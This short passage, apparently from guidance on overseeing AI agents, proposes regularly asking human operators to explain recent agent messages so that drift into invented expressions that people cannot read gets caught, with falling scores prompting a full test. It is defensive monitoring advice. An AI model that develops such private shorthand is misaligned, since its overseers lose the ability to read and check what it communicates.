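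Questioning operators regularly as they work is the best way to catch expressions that agents invent between updates. If each operator explains five recent messages a week and their scores fall steadily, that would be a reason to run a full test, even if the model and prompt haven't changed.
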